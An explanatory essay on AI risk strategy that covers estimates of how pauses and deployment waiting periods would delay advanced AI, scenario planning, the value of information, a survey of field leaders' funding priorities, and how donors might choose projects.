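In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sets out a plan that depends on how other countries respond. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's proposal.

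A plan like this needs a clear test for moving to the next step. Otherwise anyone who wanted to resume could declare that the talks had failed.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that the ideal policy would combine a cap on computing power for AI research with a "deployment lag", which would make companies do that research with models that are some months old. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the lag to have longer-term benefits. But they think the two are close enough in value that campaigners should push for whichever is significantly more feasible.

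### Estimating the effect of one delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

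Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

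| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
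| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because it happens once and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period would apply to every new model. If each model arrives later, it also starts helping to build the next one later, and the delays add up.

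Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for waiting periods are medians of very wide distributions, and those for 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumptions that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The agreement between Lifland's figures and Gould and Bostock's is weak evidence, because both come from the same group's modelling.

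The estimate of two or three days covers only lost time, and the delay could affect existential risk in other ways. Suppose an extra year before dangerous AI arrives would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. Two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.014 points. If Anthropic's security work during the six weeks lowers the risk by 0.1 points, its effect is about seven times that of the lost time. A reader of the announcement also pointed out that Anthropic was moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment, which would be a separate benefit.

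A model of AI progress can't show how long alignment will take, so people can accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether the measures are enough. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

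### Looking for ways a plan could backfire

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that a less careful developer might take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. Computing power increasingly substitutes for human researchers, because more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. On this view, the United States can slow down without giving up its main advantage.

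Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Some rough arithmetic shows how much pooling matters. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. American companies use 15% of theirs for capabilities research, the most a cap allows, while China uses 64%. The United States as a whole still does about twice as much of this research (1.35 units against 0.64). But if four equal American companies work separately and China runs a single project, each company uses only 0.34 units, about half as much as China.

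This turns a general worry about backfiring into things people can check, such as whether China is pooling its chips and how many are being smuggled in. A government could also decide beforehand which findings would make it relax the cap.

Research can backfire too. Rozendal and colleagues warn that publishing a plan can help its opponents thwart it. Bad research also makes good research harder to find. If researchers exaggerate how little anyone knows, careful people may hold back while careless ones go ahead.

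### Choosing when forecasts are weak

Estimates like Lifland's depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have often been poor. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 AI forecasting tournament whose forecasts, by one analysis, only narrowly beat chance. It recommends scenario planning, in which researchers judge a strategy against several plausible futures instead of just one.

Strategy researchers start with "strategic parameters", the uncertain features of the world that matter most to the choice. One parameter might be how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, with values of five years, 20 years or much longer. Another might be how hard alignment turns out to be, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values. Combining these two parameters gives a grid of nine scenarios.

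Looking at the parameters together is important because someone who judged each one separately could miss how they interact. For example, more time before AGI seems better if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and some people would prefer it sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Hua and Belfield studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law in different AI futures. Their parameters gave 486 combinations, so they mostly considered each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts and a computer method to reduce these to four scenarios, which are only as reliable as the forecasts. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 factors affect one another and the chance of catastrophe. The diagram shows where a strategy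 would act, but getting it right takes a great deal of work.

A small invented example shows what researchers can do with scenarios. The figures are percentage points of existential risk removed.

| Strategy | If advanced AI arrives in 3 years | If it arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten security at AI companies now | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Train many new researchers | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Help governments monitor AI companies | 1.3 | 1.2 |

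Monitoring does fairly well in both futures, though it isn't the best strategy in either. The most a funder can lose by not knowing which future will occur is 0.8 points if it chooses monitoring, 1.6 if it chooses security, and 1.9 if it chooses training. Monitoring also has the highest expected value if the chance of the three-year future is between about 40% and 53%.

Playing safe can mean giving up some expected benefit. Someone who is 80% confident that advanced AI will arrive in three years would expect security to remove 1.68 points and monitoring only 1.28. Robust strategies are most attractive to people who have little confidence in their own probabilities. Scenario planning therefore can't replace forecasting, but it can show which forecasts matter. In this example, a funder only needs to know whether the chance of early arrival is above or below about half.

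A large funder could also support all three strategies, but it would still need to decide how much to give each one.

Researchers also need a standard for judging how well a strategy works in each scenario. They can ask whether it prevents particular catastrophes, or whether it leads to what Convergence Analysis calls a "theory of victory", a description of how humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Planning to reach one good outcome is easier than planning to avoid many bad ones. But a plan that relies on a single route can fail if that route becomes unavailable, so it makes sense to check the plan against the bad outcomes too.

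A theory of victory should be plausible, help people decide what to do, and keep lowering existential risk, since even a small constant risk adds up over time. Some measures with temporary effects can still be useful because they give people time to develop lasting ones.

### When is it worth finding out first?

Information has value when it might change a decision. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on one of two options. A programme to detect new diseases would lower existential risk by 0.10 percentage points. A campaign for AI regulation has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.30 points and a 50% chance of raising it by 0.14. The campaign's expected benefit is 0.08 points, so without more information the funder should choose disease detection.

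Now suppose the funder can first spend $1 million on a study of whether the campaign would work. The funder then pays for the campaign if the study is favourable, or for disease detection if it isn't. With $9 million left, either project does nine-tenths as much.

| Choice | Expected fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|
| Fund disease detection without a study | 0.100 |
| Do a study that is always right | 0.180 |
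| Do a study that is right 80% of the time | 0.140 |
| Do a study that is right 60% of the time | 0.101 |
| Do a study that is right 80% of the time, but lose a third of the benefit by waiting | 0.094 |

A fairly accurate study is well worth a tenth of the budget. A study only slightly better than a coin toss is barely worth the money, and even the 80% study isn't worth doing if the delay does too much harm. If disease detection removed 0.35 points instead of 0.10, no study of the campaign could be worth paying for, because the funder would choose disease detection whatever the study found.

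People can also learn by acting. Suppose the funder spends the $1 million on a small trial of the campaign that is as informative as the 80% study. If the trial's effects, good or bad, are a tenth of the full campaign's, the expected fall in risk is about 0.148 points, slightly more than with the study. But if a failed trial does as much damage as a failed campaign, for example by turning officials against the whole subject, the expected fall is only 0.085 points, and the funder would have done better to choose disease detection straight away.

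Rozendal and colleagues argue for doing more strategy research before acting, mainly because they think badly informed action on existential risk can do harm that is hard to predict or reverse. Research gives more general advice and is further from being put into practice, so people have more chances to catch its mistakes.

Max, the commenter who doubted that this kind of research would find many more crucial considerations, replied that people can safely learn from the world without recommending anything, for example by studying past cases, interviewing officials or working in government. Rozendal agreed and said the warning applied to attempts to change things without enough understanding. Rozendal and colleagues also suggest that current AI policy work focus on the near and medium term, where people can still learn a good deal with less risk of lasting harm.

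Max thought that reducing uncertainty would look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like scientific research. Rozendal answered that companies rely on research too, and that they can use profits to judge whether a strategy is working, which organisations working on existential risk can't do. This lack of feedback is a good reason to expect worse strategies in the field, but it affects research as well as action, because researchers can also be wrong for years without finding out.

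During the exchange, Max told the researchers they could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. The argument about gradual disempowerment is perhaps the best later candidate for such research, since it describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require an AI system to seize power. But people had worried about machines replacing human work long before, so it is hard to say how much credit strategy research deserves.

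Rozendal and colleagues accept that action should sometimes come first. Others may be about to do something hard to reverse, such as passing a premature national AI policy, and somebody may need to limit the damage. Influence can take decades to build, so waiting for a finished strategy may mean starting too late. Researchers may also already know enough, with too few people willing or able to act on it. In that case, more research would do little good, and the money should go towards persuading people.

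### Where leaders in the field would put more resources

In February 2026, before a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees where the field should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin". Attendees answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

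AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 people wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future as good as possible, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, meaning that people on average slightly favoured giving it fewer resources.

That average combines opposing views. People who thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

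Attendees also chose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with only 15% choosing it.

These answers are about the next dollar or researcher, so they don't show which risks the attendees think are largest. One attendee said their answers mostly reflected which issues seemed most neglected.

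Researchers' priorities also depend on what they expect others to do. One respondent thought national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the field could focus less on it. The respondent thought the same agencies were more likely to cause an authoritarian state than to prevent one, so that risk needed more outside attention. Another respondent wanted to prepare so that a smaller crisis, if one came, would lead governments to act well. Such work is much more valuable if people do it before the crisis.

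Attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talented people more than it lacks money. If so, an extra million dollars for technical research might only raise salaries or move researchers from one group to another. Training new researchers could do more good, if they finish training in time to help.

A critic objected that the organisers had invited many people with a similar outlook. Well-known figures had also promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority in widely read memos, some of which were on the suggested reading list. The organisers might therefore have been measuring how much attendees agreed with ideas they had just read.

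The organisers accepted that this could have had an effect, but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and those on risks from aligned AI were popular. Many people had probably thought about these questions before, or answered before reading the memos. The organisers didn't have full data on the order in which people did things, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

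Another critic worried less about who attended than about averaging the views of people with very different levels of influence. This critic suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the prevailing view from each camp, and expected the summit to do moderately well on that test.

The wording makes the scores harder to interpret, because some people may have imagined the whole field growing and others a fixed budget to divide. For example, two people with the same priorities might both want AI-enabled takeover to get a larger share. The one who imagines growth could give misaligned AI +1, because it should grow too, while the one who imagines a fixed budget could give it −1. A score as close to zero as −0.14 could easily come from a mixture of these readings. The +0.78 for AI-enabled takeover is harder to explain this way, since both people would want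 more for it.

### How funders and donors choose

Funders should not all choose the same project, even when the ranking of projects is clear. Rozendal and colleagues recommend "hits-based giving" for strategy research, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. They expect funding this research to become less risky as the field matures and funders learn.

One reader of their post thought this applied most to very rich funders. A foundation with $10 billion may have to spend $500 million to $1 billion a year just to stop growing. It can afford occasional million-dollar grants for ideas that most people think are crazy, and if everyone likes all its grants, it is probably being too cautious. A donor who can fund only one project has more reason to be careful.

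This reasoning comes from start-up investing, where an investor can't lose more than the investment. A strange project on existential risk can do harm beyond wasting money, for instance by publishing a dangerous idea. Funders therefore have good reason to take chances on projects that might achieve nothing, but should be much warier of those that might make things worse.

Small donors have some advantages over large funders. Where the law limits how much each person may give to a political campaign, a large funder can't pay for everything, and many small gifts may be the only way to fill the gap. Small donors can also support groups that a large foundation avoids to protect its reputation.

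Donors sometimes find none of their options convincing. One donor who published their reasoning in 2025 thought misaligned AI was the largest existential risk and that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. This donor did not expect a pause in AI development, ordinary regulation or alignment research to work, but supported a pause because the alternatives seemed worse. That reasoning is consistent, but when every plan looks bad, it may also be worth paying someone to look for a better one.

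### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

Some people argue that AI will arrive so soon, and change so much, that work on other risks no longer matters. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people shortened their forecasts in November after a report by METR. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many people who remain sceptical.

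Aligned, superintelligent AI could plausibly solve some of the other problems, though the most optimistic version of the argument is that it will solve them all. AI could help design vaccines, for example, and a pathogen cannot use AI to resist them. But peace between nuclear powers also requires governments to trust each other, and each side would have AI advisers working for its own interests. Solutions may also take years to put into practice.

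A more pessimistic version, that misaligned AI will make everything else irrelevant, is close to true only for people who think such a catastrophe is very likely. At a 10% chance, other work keeps 90% of its value. A nuclear war could also make other work irrelevant, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. The two risks differ in degree, although a large enough difference can still decide where the money should go.

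Others say that AI will change the world so unpredictably that it would be better to save resources and wait. Waiting can be sensible if a plan is likely to become obsolete. But experts leave a field without funding, and they might not be available when needed. Much current work on AI could become obsolete just as quickly, so the argument gives no general reason to favour AI over everything else.

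All three versions reduce the value of other work, but by very different amounts. Suppose a nuclear programme would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points a year for 20 years, or 0.2 points in total. If AI settles humanity's future in five years, for better or worse, the programme lowers risk by only 0.05 points and loses three-quarters of its value. If this and the full 20-year run are equally likely, the expected reduction is 0.125 points, a loss of less than half.

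Short timelines favour quick results within every field, including AI safety. A programme that spent ten years training people before they did anything useful would lose all its benefits if AI arrived in five, whereas one that produced all its benefits in the first two years would be unaffected.

Some work on other risks would also help people get through the arrival of advanced AI. Better communication between nuclear powers could prevent a war during an AI race, and stronger defences against pandemics would help if someone used AI to design a disease. Such projects become more urgent the sooner advanced AI arrives. The argument from short timelines therefore supports checking how soon each project would produce results, whether AI could soon do it better, and whether it would make the AI transition safer, but it does not justify dropping every field except AI.

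### Choosing research projects

One way for researchers to choose what to study is to imagine having $20 million to give away, and list what they would want to know before giving it. A question belongs near the top of the list if its answer could change where they would give the money. For example, a funder might want to know how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, because the answer affects how much to spend on reducing the risk from nuclear war compared with the risk from AI.

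Rozendal and colleagues suggest working at the most general level where new information could still change the plan. If people are unsure whether to prioritise AI or pandemics, they should work on that question before the details of a particular treaty.

Allan Dafoe, whom they quote as director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a different approach for his field. He thinks people are too unsure which core problems are precise and separate enough to work on, so newcomers should get a feel for the research landscape instead of hunting for the single most valuable question. The two approaches suit different people, because a funder has to compare whole fields, whereas someone starting out may not know enough to do that and can learn by working on a reasonable problem.

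Either approach depends on "research taste", the judgement of which projects are worth doing. AI systems are taking on more research, so their taste matters too. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in choosing experiments with that of human experts. The researchers recruited 24 people with experience related to the tasks, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford.

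The experts spent four to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before seeing the full task. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same limits on time and computing power. The same AI model wrote the code for all of them, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. This is a sensible way to separate judgement from programming skill.

The researchers use the best human attempt at each task as the standard, which is demanding. If two experts and an AI system were all equally good, the AI system would beat both experts only about a third of the time. A system that fell short of this standard on most tasks could therefore still have better taste than a typical expert.

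Strategy research is harder to test in this way. An experiment gives researchers a result they can score within hours or days, but nobody can observe how the next 20 years would have gone if a funder had chosen pandemics over AI. Good taste in experiments is therefore only weak evidence that a person or an AI system would choose well between research programmes.
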